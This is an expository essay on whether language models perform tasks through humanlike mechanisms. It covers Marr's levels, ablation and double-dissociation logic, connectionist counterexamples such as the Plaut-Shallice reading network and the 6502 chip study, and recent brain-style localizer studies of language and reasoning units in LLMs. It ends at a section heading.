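# Whether language models perform tasks through the mechanisms humans use

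## What counts as the same mechanism, and how selective damage tests it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. These models now add numbers, write stories and answer questions about what a character believes, often as well as people do. Researchers in cognitive neuroscience and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) have started to test by experiment whether the models do these things the way people do. They want to compare mechanisms, meaning the parts of a system and the steps those parts carry out to produce a behaviour.

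The difference affects how far we can trust a test score. Someone who passes a test of three-digit addition can almost certainly add other three-digit numbers, because people who can add usually have a general method. A model with the same score may have no such method. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can judge whether one sentence follows from another just from the words they share, and how its score can drop to chance when the test removes that cue.

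Two people can also perform the same task through different mechanisms. In *It's as Simple as One, Two, Three*, Feynman (1988) recalled that as a physics graduate student at Princeton, he practised counting silently to 60 at a steady pace and finished in about 48 seconds nearly every time. He could read while he counted, but he could not talk. John Tukey, later a well-known statistician, kept time just as well, but he could talk while counting and could not read. Feynman was saying the numbers to himself, whereas Tukey was watching an imagined tape with numbers on it go by. Their timing could not reveal this difference, but adding a second task did, because each man failed at whatever competed with his own way of counting. Feynman thought there was no way to beat such a test. The principle is sound, but his claim is a little strong, because interference shows that two activities compete for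 something without showing what it is.

The same thing can happen within one person. *Abacus in the Brain* (Tanaka, Seki and colleagues, 2012) describes a 57-year-old neuropsychologist who had learned as a child to do sums by moving beads on an imagined abacus. After a stroke in her right hemisphere, she could not picture the abacus for some months and calculated in words instead. She added series of ten numbers in a brain scanner six months after the stroke, and again at thirteen months, when the image had come back. She got every trial right both times, so her scores alone would not have revealed the change in method. But activity in Broca's area and other left-hemisphere regions associated with language was higher in the first session, while a parietal region associated with spatial imagery was more active in the second. At thirteen months, Tanaka and colleagues also asked her to hold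 eight digits in mind while pictures appeared on a screen. She recalled 12 of 15 sequences when the pictures showed faces or grey rectangles, and 6 of 15 when they showed an abacus. These results come from one left-handed patient and few trials, and the abacus pictures may just have been harder to ignore.

### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for comparing mechanisms comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the computational level as the system's goal and its inputs and outputs, the algorithmic level as how the system represents those inputs and what procedure it applies to them, and the implementation level as the physical material or software that carries out the procedure. For addition, the computational level is the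 function that takes 86 and 15 to 101. Adding column by column and carrying the one is an algorithm for this function, and so is sliding beads on an abacus. Brain cells, wooden beads and transistors are implementations.

A person and a model match most easily at the computational level, where both compute addition if both give the right sums. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places the training objective, predicting the next piece of text, at this level. On that description, a model that adds is predicting text in which the sums happen to be correct. A person and a model cannot literally match at the implementation level, since one is living tissue and the other is arithmetic on chips. The interesting question is therefore whether they match at the algorithmic level.

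Here, "algorithm" means the steps a trained model uses to perform a task. Some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so "the algorithm" meant the rule that adjusts a network during training. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now study the representations and algorithms of the trained model itself. The distinction matters because a child and a network might learn addition in very different ways and still add by the same steps.

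But how alike do two procedures have to be before they count as the same? A pair of very small networks shows how awkward this gets. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Their dial had 59 numbers. Two slightly different designs both learned the task, and both came to represent each number as a point on a circle, with the number *t* at the angle *wt* for some fixed step *w*. From there they diverged:

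- The "clock" network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. It gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
- The "pizza" network averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Its score is the same cosine multiplied by an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|.

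The extra factor shrinks every score when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle, without changing which score is highest. When the numbers lie exactly opposite each other, it shrinks every score to zero. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the correct sums are 8 and 10. The clock procedure can tell these pairs apart, but the pizza procedure cannot. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different steps at once. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at the distances between *a* and *b* that the formula predicts. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network reached 100%.

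*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both networks carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem (a rule for recovering a number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones). In both, a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds to numbers at regular intervals from it, and groups of neurons with different intervals together identify the answer. Both papers can be right, because the networks can share this procedure and still use different mechanisms when described in more detail. A claim that a model does something "the way people do" therefore means very little until it states the level of detail.

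### The parts of a transformer, and how to switch them off

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each containing attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the list for "are" can include information from the list for "keys" six words earlier. Each neuron is a number, computed by taking a weighted sum of the numbers at a single position and applying a simple formula to the result. It resembles a brain cell only loosely. Heads and neurons add to the list at their position rather than overwriting it. Every later layer reads this running total, which engineers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the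 total at the final position into a score for every token that might come next.

Because the whole computation is open to inspection, an experimenter can damage a model far more precisely than a stroke damages a brain. A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, and Tanaka and colleagues could not say which part of their patient's large lesion had caused the loss of her abacus skill. In ablation, the experimenter switches off chosen parts of a model, or replaces their activity, and then checks what the model can no longer do. The damage is exact and reversible, and the experimenter can repeat it on the same model as often as needed.

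Choosing which parts to damage is difficult. Researchers often look for the circuit for a task, the subset of parts and connections that is enough to produce the model's behaviour on it. To find one, they use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ in a single detail which changes the correct answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) pair 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and a sentence about a key with the same sentence about keys. Because the two inputs are otherwise identical, any difference between them inside the model has to do with that detail.

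The direct test would be to run the model on 86 + 15, swap in one neuron's activity from the run on 86 + 16, measure how far the answer shifts towards 102, and repeat this for every other neuron. That takes far too long in a large model, so attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps together. For each neuron, it multiplies the difference in activity between the two inputs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes with that neuron's activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4. The swap should then lower the model's preference for 101 by about 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

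This estimate can be wrong because it treats the model's response as linear, which it is not. Han and colleagues therefore use it only to rank neurons. They ablate the top 0.1% for each task and measure the actual effect on the model. Their main ablation replaces the neurons' activity with their activity on the other problem in the minimal pair, which removes what they contribute to distinguishing the two problems and leaves their other contributions intact. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity gave similar results. Ablation of this kind shows that certain parts are necessary, but showing that they form a circuit also requires showing that they are sufficient.

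### What a dissociation can prove

Suppose someone ablates a set of neurons and the model gets worse at arithmetic but stays good at grammar. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation, and have long used dissociations in people with brain damage to argue about how the mind is organised. The table below gives invented accuracies for a model that scores 90% on both tasks when intact.

| Invented figures | Arithmetic | Grammar |
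|---|---|---|
| After ablation 1 | 45% | 88% |
| After ablation 2 | 87% | 50% |

Ablation 1 alone gives a single dissociation, which doesn't establish that the model uses different mechanisms for arithmetic and grammar, because arithmetic may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one shared resource, and arithmetic needs 80% of it intact while grammar needs only 40%. Damage that leaves 50% will impair arithmetic but not grammar, even though both tasks use the same mechanism.

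This explanation cannot account for ablation 2. The damage would impair grammar only if it left less than 40% of the resource, and arithmetic, which needs 80%, would then fail too. But the arithmetic score in the table is 87%. Together, the two ablations form a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

The argument does not depend on the particular thresholds. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) makes it for measures of visual awareness, and it applies directly here. Let *r* be the amount of the shared resource that survives, and assume only that neither task gets worse as *r* grows. Arithmetic is worse after ablation 1 than after ablation 2, so ablation 1 must have left less of the resource. Grammar therefore cannot be better after ablation 1, but the table shows 88% after ablation 1 and 50% after ablation 2.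 So no single resource of this kind can explain both columns. The argument does not require the two tasks to be equally hard, or either task to be completely unharmed.

The proof assumes that more of the resource never hurts performance. A single process that helped arithmetic but impaired grammar could produce the crossed pattern alone. Kadlec and van Rooij, building on earlier work by Dunn and Kirsner, therefore recommend a stricter pattern called the reversed association, which is sufficient for inferring at least two processes. It requires three conditions, with performance on the two tasks changing in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. In the example, the intact model can serve as the third condition if at least one of the small drops, from 90% to 88% or from 90% to 87%, is not noise.

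Even then, "at least two processes" is a much weaker claim than "two separate modules". Two tasks could share nearly all their parts, with one small part peculiar to each, and damage to those small parts would produce the pattern in the table above. Chater concluded that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers have to weigh each case on its merits alongside other evidence. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that separate modules may be the best explanation of a double dissociation, though never the only possible one. Davies also notes that work on artificial networks has added rival explanations, and the next section shows that networks without modules can produce double dissociations. Davies's formulation seems better, because the strength of an inference to the best explanation depends on how good the rival explanations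 are.

A second limit matters particularly when comparing people with models. Dissociations show which tasks share parts, but not what those parts do. If damage can impair language and arithmetic separately in both a brain and a model, the two systems divide the work similarly, but each might still add by steps the other never uses, as the clock and pizza networks do.

### The human networks that serve as a yardstick

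Testing whether a model divides its work as people do requires knowing how people divide theirs. Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks activity across the brain while someone performs a task. Researchers identify a specialised region with a localizer, a contrast between responses to two sets of stimuli, and then check what else the region responds to. Han and colleagues use four brain networks from this literature as their standard of comparison.

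The language network lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. According to the evidence that Mahowald and colleagues review, it responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Similarly, some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak and to understand speech, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. Taken alone, this is a single dissociation, which could also arise if language were just the more demanding task, but then following a simple sentence would have to tax the brain more than chess does. For knowledge of the world, there is also evidence in the other direction, because people with semantic dementia go on speaking but lose track of facts such as the usual colour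 of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

The multiple demand network is named for the many kinds of effortful problem that engage it, including mathematics, logic and understanding code. These problems engage it even when they are presented in words, as they are to a language model. Patients with more damage to this network tend to do worse on standard tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel problems.

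The theory of mind network is active when people work out what someone believes, wants or intends. In a typical test, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and participants predict where the absent character will look for it. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) treats this reasoning as the clearest case of the language system passing information to another part of the brain, chiefly a region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes.

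The intuitive physics network, in parietal and frontal cortex, helps people predict how objects will behave, such as whether a stack will topple. Most studies of it have used pictures and films, but the same regions also respond more to word problems about physical situations than to word problems about social ones. It is the least settled of the four networks. Mahowald and colleagues list physical reasoning among the functions of the multiple demand network, whereas Han and colleagues assign it to a separate network. The four networks are still a usable standard for comparing models with humans, but a model that failed to separate physics from mathematics would depart less clearly from the human pattern than one that failed to separate language from mathematics. The four also leave out some abilities, such as following a story over many sentences, which seems to depend on another system,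 the default network.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues based a way of judging language models on this account of the brain, in a paper first circulated in 2023. They distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. An English speaker who has it knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" is correct even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In people, the language network supports formal competence, while functional competence also needs the other networks.

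The distinction between language and reasoning guards against assuming that a system that writes fluently must also think well, or that one that reasons badly cannot be a good model of human language. Global aphasia is evidence against both assumptions, because people who have it lose most of their language but can still reason.

They judged the formal competence in English of the models of the time to be close to the human level. One model, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, scored 86% on a test of grammatical minimal pairs on which people score 89%. They called functional competence patchy. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Other researchers tested an early claim that models had mastered theory of mind by adding simple controls, such as telling the absent character where the object had gone, and scores fell below chance. Models have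 since improved greatly on functional tasks. For the six that Han and colleagues tested in 2026, average scores ranged from 81% on physical reasoning to 85% on language.

Mahowald and colleagues also made a conjecture, which has held up better than their verdict. They suggested that a model able to use language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for formal and functional competence, whether engineers built in the separation or training produced it. They granted that a system without this division could in principle behave the same way. Better scores therefore cannot show whether a model has the division, so experimenters have had to look for it inside the models.

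## Tests on systems whose design is known

Neuropsychologists infer how the brain is organized from cases where damage impairs one ability and spares another, but they have no plan of the brain to check their theories against. Researchers can test this reasoning on a network or chip they already understand by damaging it, drawing conclusions as a neuropsychologist would, and comparing those conclusions with the design. Several groups have done so, and the reasoning led to wrong conclusions often enough to concern anyone who ablates parts of a language model.

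### The assumptions behind the method

Neuropsychologists have stated the assumptions behind their arguments. Davies begins with modularity, the assumption that the mind consists of components that work somewhat independently. In 1986 Alfonso Caramazza named two more, universality and transparency. Universality means that all healthy people have the same components with the same links between them. Researchers need this assumption to compare two patients, because otherwise a double dissociation might only show that the patients differed before they were injured. Transparency, which Max Coltheart calls subtractivity, means that damage can weaken or remove components but cannot add new ones.

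A patient can find a new way to do a task without violating subtractivity, because the new method may use components the patient had all along. The woman who calculated in words while she could not picture her abacus is probably an example.

Ablation experiments meet these last two assumptions better than patient studies do. Two ablations of one model start from an identical system, and the model's connections stay fixed afterwards, although the remaining parts can sometimes compensate immediately for what was removed. The universality assumption is much less safe across models, since the clock and pizza networks learned the same task but use different procedures.

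In 1994 Martha Farah drew attention to another assumption, which she called locality. It holds that components interact so little that damage to one leaves the others working as before. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) reports that Farah used several models with freely interacting parts to show that double dissociations can occur even when locality is false.

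### A reading network without a module for concrete words

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean" and usually find concrete words much easier than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. Only one known patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. He could read "applause" and "evidence" but not "milk" or "tree". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, built a network that produced both patterns without separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Separate modules in the brain would be the obvious explanation for the patients' results.

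The network mapped a word's spelling to its meaning, and its meaning to its sound. Its vocabulary was 40 four-letter words, arranged in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Each pair had one concrete and one abstract word. A word's meaning was a pattern over 98 units, each standing for a feature such as "found in woods" or "has duration". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7. Plaut and Shallice based this difference on earlier evidence that people find it easier to think of things to say about a concrete word.

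Two pathways helped the network arrive at a meaning:

- The direct pathway ran from the letters through 10 intermediate units to the meaning units.
- The clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to 10 clean-up units and back again. As activity went round this loop, it turned a roughly correct meaning into an exact one. If the direct pathway supplied most of the features of "rope", for instance, the loop could fill in the missing ones.

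Plaut and Shallice trained the network by back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error in the output. They added random noise to the spellings so that the network would learn to handle imperfect input. After 4,700 passes through the vocabulary, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value. They separately trained the part that produces sounds, then joined the two parts. The complete network read all 40 words correctly.

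They then removed a random share of one set of connections and counted the words that the network still read correctly. They repeated this 50 times for each set of connections and each level of damage. These are some of the results:

| Damaged connections | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Meaning units to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
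| Meaning units to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to the direct pathway gave concrete words an average advantage of 22.3 percentage points over abstract words. Moderate damage to the clean-up pathway produced no reliable difference between the two, but severe damage favoured abstract words. The last result fits what is known of the patient CAV, whose reading was very poor at first.

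This happens because concrete words have more features than abstract words. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which together drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can repair much of the word's meaning when the direct pathway is faulty. An abstract word has too few features to get much of this help, so it depends more on the direct pathway. Severe damage to the loop removes this support from concrete words, but the intact direct pathway can still handle many abstract words.

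Plaut and Shallice found some support for this explanation in the undamaged network. Its clean-up units settled close to 0 or 1 for concrete words but often stayed near 0.5 for abstract words, which suggests that these units contributed less to abstract meanings. However, if abstract words rely more on the direct pathway, one might also expect their activity patterns to reflect meaning more closely than those of concrete words before the clean-up begins. Instead, the patterns for concrete words reflected meaning more closely even at that stage.

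The network also made some of the same errors as patients. After damage to the direct pathway, it often replaced an abstract word with its concrete partner, so "tact" might become "tart". These swaps made up 15.6% of errors, compared with 3.9% for swaps in the other direction.

In the last row of the table, accuracy is lower for concrete words and higher for abstract words than in the first row. No single shared resource can explain both differences, provided that more of it never hurts. The intact network, which reads every word correctly, supplies the third condition needed for a reversed association. The reasoning from the previous section therefore leads to the conclusion that at least two processes are involved, which is correct because the network has two pathways. But it would be a mistake to call one pathway the concrete module and the other the abstract module, because both work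 on every word.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, used this kind of network to make the general case against inferring modules from double dissociations. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the result and thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the two damaged places should be called "modules". That is partly right, but the word affects what people expect. Someone who infers a module for abstract words will expect damage to it to leave concrete words alone, and this network has no place where damage would do that.

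Plaut and Shallice chose the features by hand, so their simulation cannot show that human brains represent abstract words this sparsely, but it is still a counterexample to the inference.

### Opposite deficits by chance

Another problem is that the averages in the table hide differences between individual damaged networks. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, point out that in Plaut's simulations random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending partly on which connections the network happened to lose.

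They found the same thing in a simpler network, which linked the sounds of 80 words directly to their meanings. They trained ten versions from different random starting points, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from sound to meaning. At every level of damage, some copies did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words, so two patients with opposite deficits could have damage to the same pathway. Damage to the connections among the meaning units affected only concrete words. This is a short conference report, and the network was trained on only 20 abstract words, so a few words could have had a large effect by chance.

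Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that apparent double dissociations can just be the two ends of a bell curve. They damaged a network that had a single mechanism, and its performance varied enough to produce some extreme cases in each direction.

A small test can produce extreme scores even when all the patients have the same damage. If patients have an even chance of reading any word, concrete or abstract, and each is tested on 20 words of each kind, about 4% will score at least 30 percentage points higher on concrete words, and another 4% will do the reverse. A researcher who sees a hundred such patients could report the most extreme one in each direction as a double dissociation. With 200 words of each kind, gaps this large would almost never occur. This objection doesn't apply to the averages reported by Plaut and Shallice, because each is based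 on 50 separate lesions and 20 words.

Bullinaria raises a related problem with small networks, in which one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) can contribute so much to an answer that it acts as a module by itself. He compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. In the smaller network, many single contributions to an output unit were larger than the total of all contributions, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel. Removing one of these could change the answer completely, but they were rare in the larger network. In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria had found that double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, leaving only a single dissociation in which items that follow a rule survive more damage than exceptions. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the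 task requires.

Large networks can still give misleading results, because training on an item more often also protects it from damage, and irregular words in English tend to be common. Bullinaria reports that a large network without modules can show a strong double dissociation between frequent exceptions and rare regular items, even when the damage is spread across the whole network. The same problem applies when comparing two tasks in a language model, since the training text may contain far more examples of one than of the other.

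### Comparing the damage with what the units do

The reading network shows that a pathway can affect two kinds of word differently without being specialized for either. Medler and colleagues looked for the same mismatch between effect and specialization in single units. They trained small networks, worked out what each hidden unit responded to, and then ablated the units one at a time by holding their activity at zero.

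One task was to copy eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1, so 00001010 became 00001101. Ablation led to the right account of one network with 16 hidden units. Ten units each represented a single input digit, and removing any of them mainly harmed ordinary copying. Three others represented the exceptions, and removing those mainly harmed the exceptions. The last three had no clear role, and the network performed almost as well without them.

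It did less well on a second task, in which a network with nine hidden units classified logical arguments. Removing one unit produced 192 errors, all on arguments of the form "not both A and B". Removing another also produced 192 errors, all on "if A then B" arguments. The second unit responded to both forms, even though such a clean double dissociation suggests a separate unit for each.

Medler and colleagues conclude that ablation alone would have misled them about the network. But the ablation result seems correct about what the network needed, since the network could classify "not both" arguments without the second unit, even though that unit carried information about them. Ablation measures which parts a system needs, while recordings of activity measure what a part responds to. Both findings can be correct, but a researcher who has only one may easily mistake it for the other.

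### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The most widely known test of this kind is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, which made it possible to simulate the 3,510 transistors they had identified. The simulated chip could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, three Atari games that Jonas and Kording treated as if they were behaviours of an animal.

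They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as stopped if the chip never drew the game's first picture. Of the transistors, 1,560 each stopped all three games when disabled, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest stopped none. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders form a double dissociation, which implies that each game has its own transistors.

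Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to small general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor may be essential to only one of the three games just because that game uses a certain operation before its first picture and the other two do not. If a fourth game used the same operation, the "Donkey Kong transistor" would matter to that game too.

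The method of damage may have added to the confusion. A transistor that is stuck on can send signals where there should be none, so some games may have failed because of this interference rather than because they needed that transistor. Replacing a neuron's activity in a language model with an unusual value could cause the same problem, so it helps that Han and colleagues got similar results with several kinds of replacement.

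Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from damaging the chip if they could have made it repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum, because a whole game involves too many operations at once. The minimal pairs used on language models partly achieve this, since each pair isolates a single detail of the task. But a neuron found to matter for sums in this way might also matter for dates, prices or page numbers, and researchers would have to test those tasks to find out.

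A correct map of a system's parts may not explain how the system works. In Brown's (2014) parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She is right that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

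### How much of the method survives

Supporters of the method anticipated some of these problems. According to Bullinaria, Tim Shallice's 1988 book listed several kinds of system without modules that could produce double dissociations, including ones with overlapping processing regions. Shallice defended the narrower claim that nobody had yet obtained a strong double dissociation from two lesions within a single, properly distributed network. His later work with Plaut does not clearly refute this, because the two lesions were on different pathways. Bullinaria's result with frequent exceptions and rare regular items challenges the claim more directly.

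John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that double dissociations do not in general justify inferring separate modules, and they returned to the question in a 2003 paper, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* Their earlier work also led to a stricter test, the reversed association. The reading network passes that test but has no module for either kind of word. A better statistical test can strengthen the case for a second process without identifying what that process does.

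Davies replies that no science deduces its theories from its evidence, so it is odd to hold double dissociations to that standard. He has a point, although Teuber invited the criticism by saying that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation.

Double dissociations are still somewhat weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because the reading network provides a strong alternative explanation. Two tasks can dissociate because they rely on the same pathways to different degrees. This explanation is possible whenever the tasks differ in the richness of their material or in how often the system has practised them, as they do in most of the comparisons that researchers make in language models.

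A crossed pattern is good evidence that a system has at least two parts on which the tasks depend to different degrees, provided the pattern appears with many test items and many separate lesions and the researcher has not picked out the extreme cases. The reading network and the chip both have such parts. Naming the parts after the tasks requires further evidence about what each part does.

Ablation can help show which mechanism a network uses when a researcher already has a theory of the steps. When Zhong and colleagues cut the pizza network down to a single circle, its errors fell on the inputs their formula predicted. The clock procedure is not especially prone to error on those inputs, so the pattern of errors could distinguish between the two mechanisms in a way that a general drop in accuracy could not.

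## Whether language and kinds of reasoning separate inside models

People who lose most of their language after a stroke can often still reason. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) conclude that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. According to Scientific American, Fedorenko thinks the brain handles language and thought separately, so people can solve unfamiliar problems and reason about one another without relying on words.

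Logic is a hard case for this view because logical arguments are usually expressed in sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. According to *Separating logic and language*, a summary by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they found that people with severely impaired language could still do well on logical reasoning tasks. Brain scans also showed that logical reasoning did not engage the language areas.

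Other evidence suggests that reasoning depends on language. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) describe their earlier finding that people with worse aphasia also do worse on complex reasoning tests, including Raven's Matrices, in which people complete a visual pattern. The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* adds that aphasia affected items that require reasoning about relations more than items that people can solve by matching patterns. But a large stroke is likely to damage both the language areas and nearby tissue that matters for reasoning, which would produce this correlation even if reasoning did not depend on language. Patients who reason well with very little language are stronger evidence that the two can separate.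 Language may still help people who have it solve difficult problems.

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* describes an experiment that avoids the problem of large strokes by using brain stimulation to briefly inhibit a small region in healthy adults. Inhibiting part of Broca's area made people worse at a linguistic reasoning task but not at deduction. Inhibiting a region near the top of the frontal lobe lowered their scores on deduction but not on the linguistic task. This drop was not statistically significant, so the result is a little short of a double dissociation.

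If models separate language from reasoning in the same way, an experimenter should be able to damage either one without damaging the other. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for this separation.

### A brain-imaging test for language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localizer that neuroscientists use to find a person's language network to 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND", and looked for units that responded more to the sentences. Each unit was one number in the residual stream as it leaves a layer, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.

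For each unit, they calculated

*t* = (average activity on sentences − average activity on non-words) / √(*v*₁/240 + *v*₂/240),

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the unit's activity on the two sets. A unit gets a high *t* if it responds more to sentences and does so consistently. AlKhamissi and colleagues treated the units with the highest values as the model's language network.

They then set between 0.125% and 1% of the units to zero in ten of the models. Zeroing even 0.125%, which is about 164 units in the Llama model, clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks across the ten models. The effect size was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 when they zeroed the same number of random units. When they zeroed 1%, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but when they zeroed a random 1%, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

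The units' responses also resembled those of the human language network. The units were most active for ordinary sentences and less active for scrambled words, nonsense sentences with English grammar, equations, and computer code.

But a model that writes "foolfoolfool" may have lost more than its language. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that the damage could be an artefact of setting units to zero. Units are rarely at zero in normal use, so forcing them there can disrupt later layers regardless of what the units do. Each model also has a few outlier units whose activity is up to 20 times that of others in the same layer, and just recording their values imprecisely can ruin the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer selected some of these outliers because their activity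 is so large.

Size alone would not give an outlier a high *t*, because multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the formula equally. But an outlier that also responds consistently to sentences would still be on the list, and setting it to zero could do much more damage than its role in language would explain. The comparison with random units does not rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

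AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that ablating a model's language units leaves it unable to understand its input, so it can no longer do any task presented in words. They contrast this with people with aphasia, who can be given puzzles made of shapes or pictures. Because a language model has only text, one that fails a reasoning problem after this damage may have lost the ability to reason or may just be unable to read the question.

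### The same test for mathematics and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted localizers for the multiple demand network and the theory of mind network. The multiple demand localizer compares hard sums with easy ones. The theory of mind localizer compares ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve a mismatch with reality, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to work out what someone thinks.

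Ablating the top 1% of units gave evidence of a specialised reasoning system in three of ten models and of a specialised theory of mind system in four. There was evidence in Phi-3.5-Mini of a reasoning system but not of a theory of mind system. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues thought larger models might be more specialised.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested larger models with stricter controls. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each, they ablated the 1% of units the localizer ranked highest, the 1% it ranked lowest, or a random 1%, repeating the random choice 15 times. They tested theory of mind on three sets of stories and conversations, and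 mathematical reasoning on three other benchmarks, two of which include images.

Removing the top-ranked units did not reliably hurt performance more than removing the others on any of the six benchmarks. On a large set of mathematics questions, removing the bottom-ranked units hurt performance significantly more. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, the units picked out by the mathematics localizer mattered more than those picked out by the theory of mind localizer.

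Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom-ranked units as the least active during the task, but they ranked units by *t*, and the lowest values of *t* are negative. Units with negative values respond more to easy sums than to hard ones. They may well be important for mathematics, which makes the result for the bottom-ranked units less surprising. This does not explain why the top-ranked units mattered no more than random ones, or why the mathematics units mattered so much for theory of mind.

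The localizers may be at fault. The hard sums used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers up to 20, so a unit that responds to longer numbers would be selected even if it didn't help to add them. The theory of mind localizer compares only two sets of ten stories, so some units will respond differently to them by chance. Even if no unit distinguished the two sets, about 1% would have a *t* above 2.55. Since a localizer always returns its top 1% of units, its output doesn't show whether they are specialised. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

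These failures are therefore weak evidence against separate reasoning systems in models, and better evidence that a contrast that works in a brain scanner can fail in a model. A localizer selects units by what they respond to, but Medler and colleagues showed in small networks that a unit can respond to something without being needed to process it.

### Comparing circuits for ten tasks

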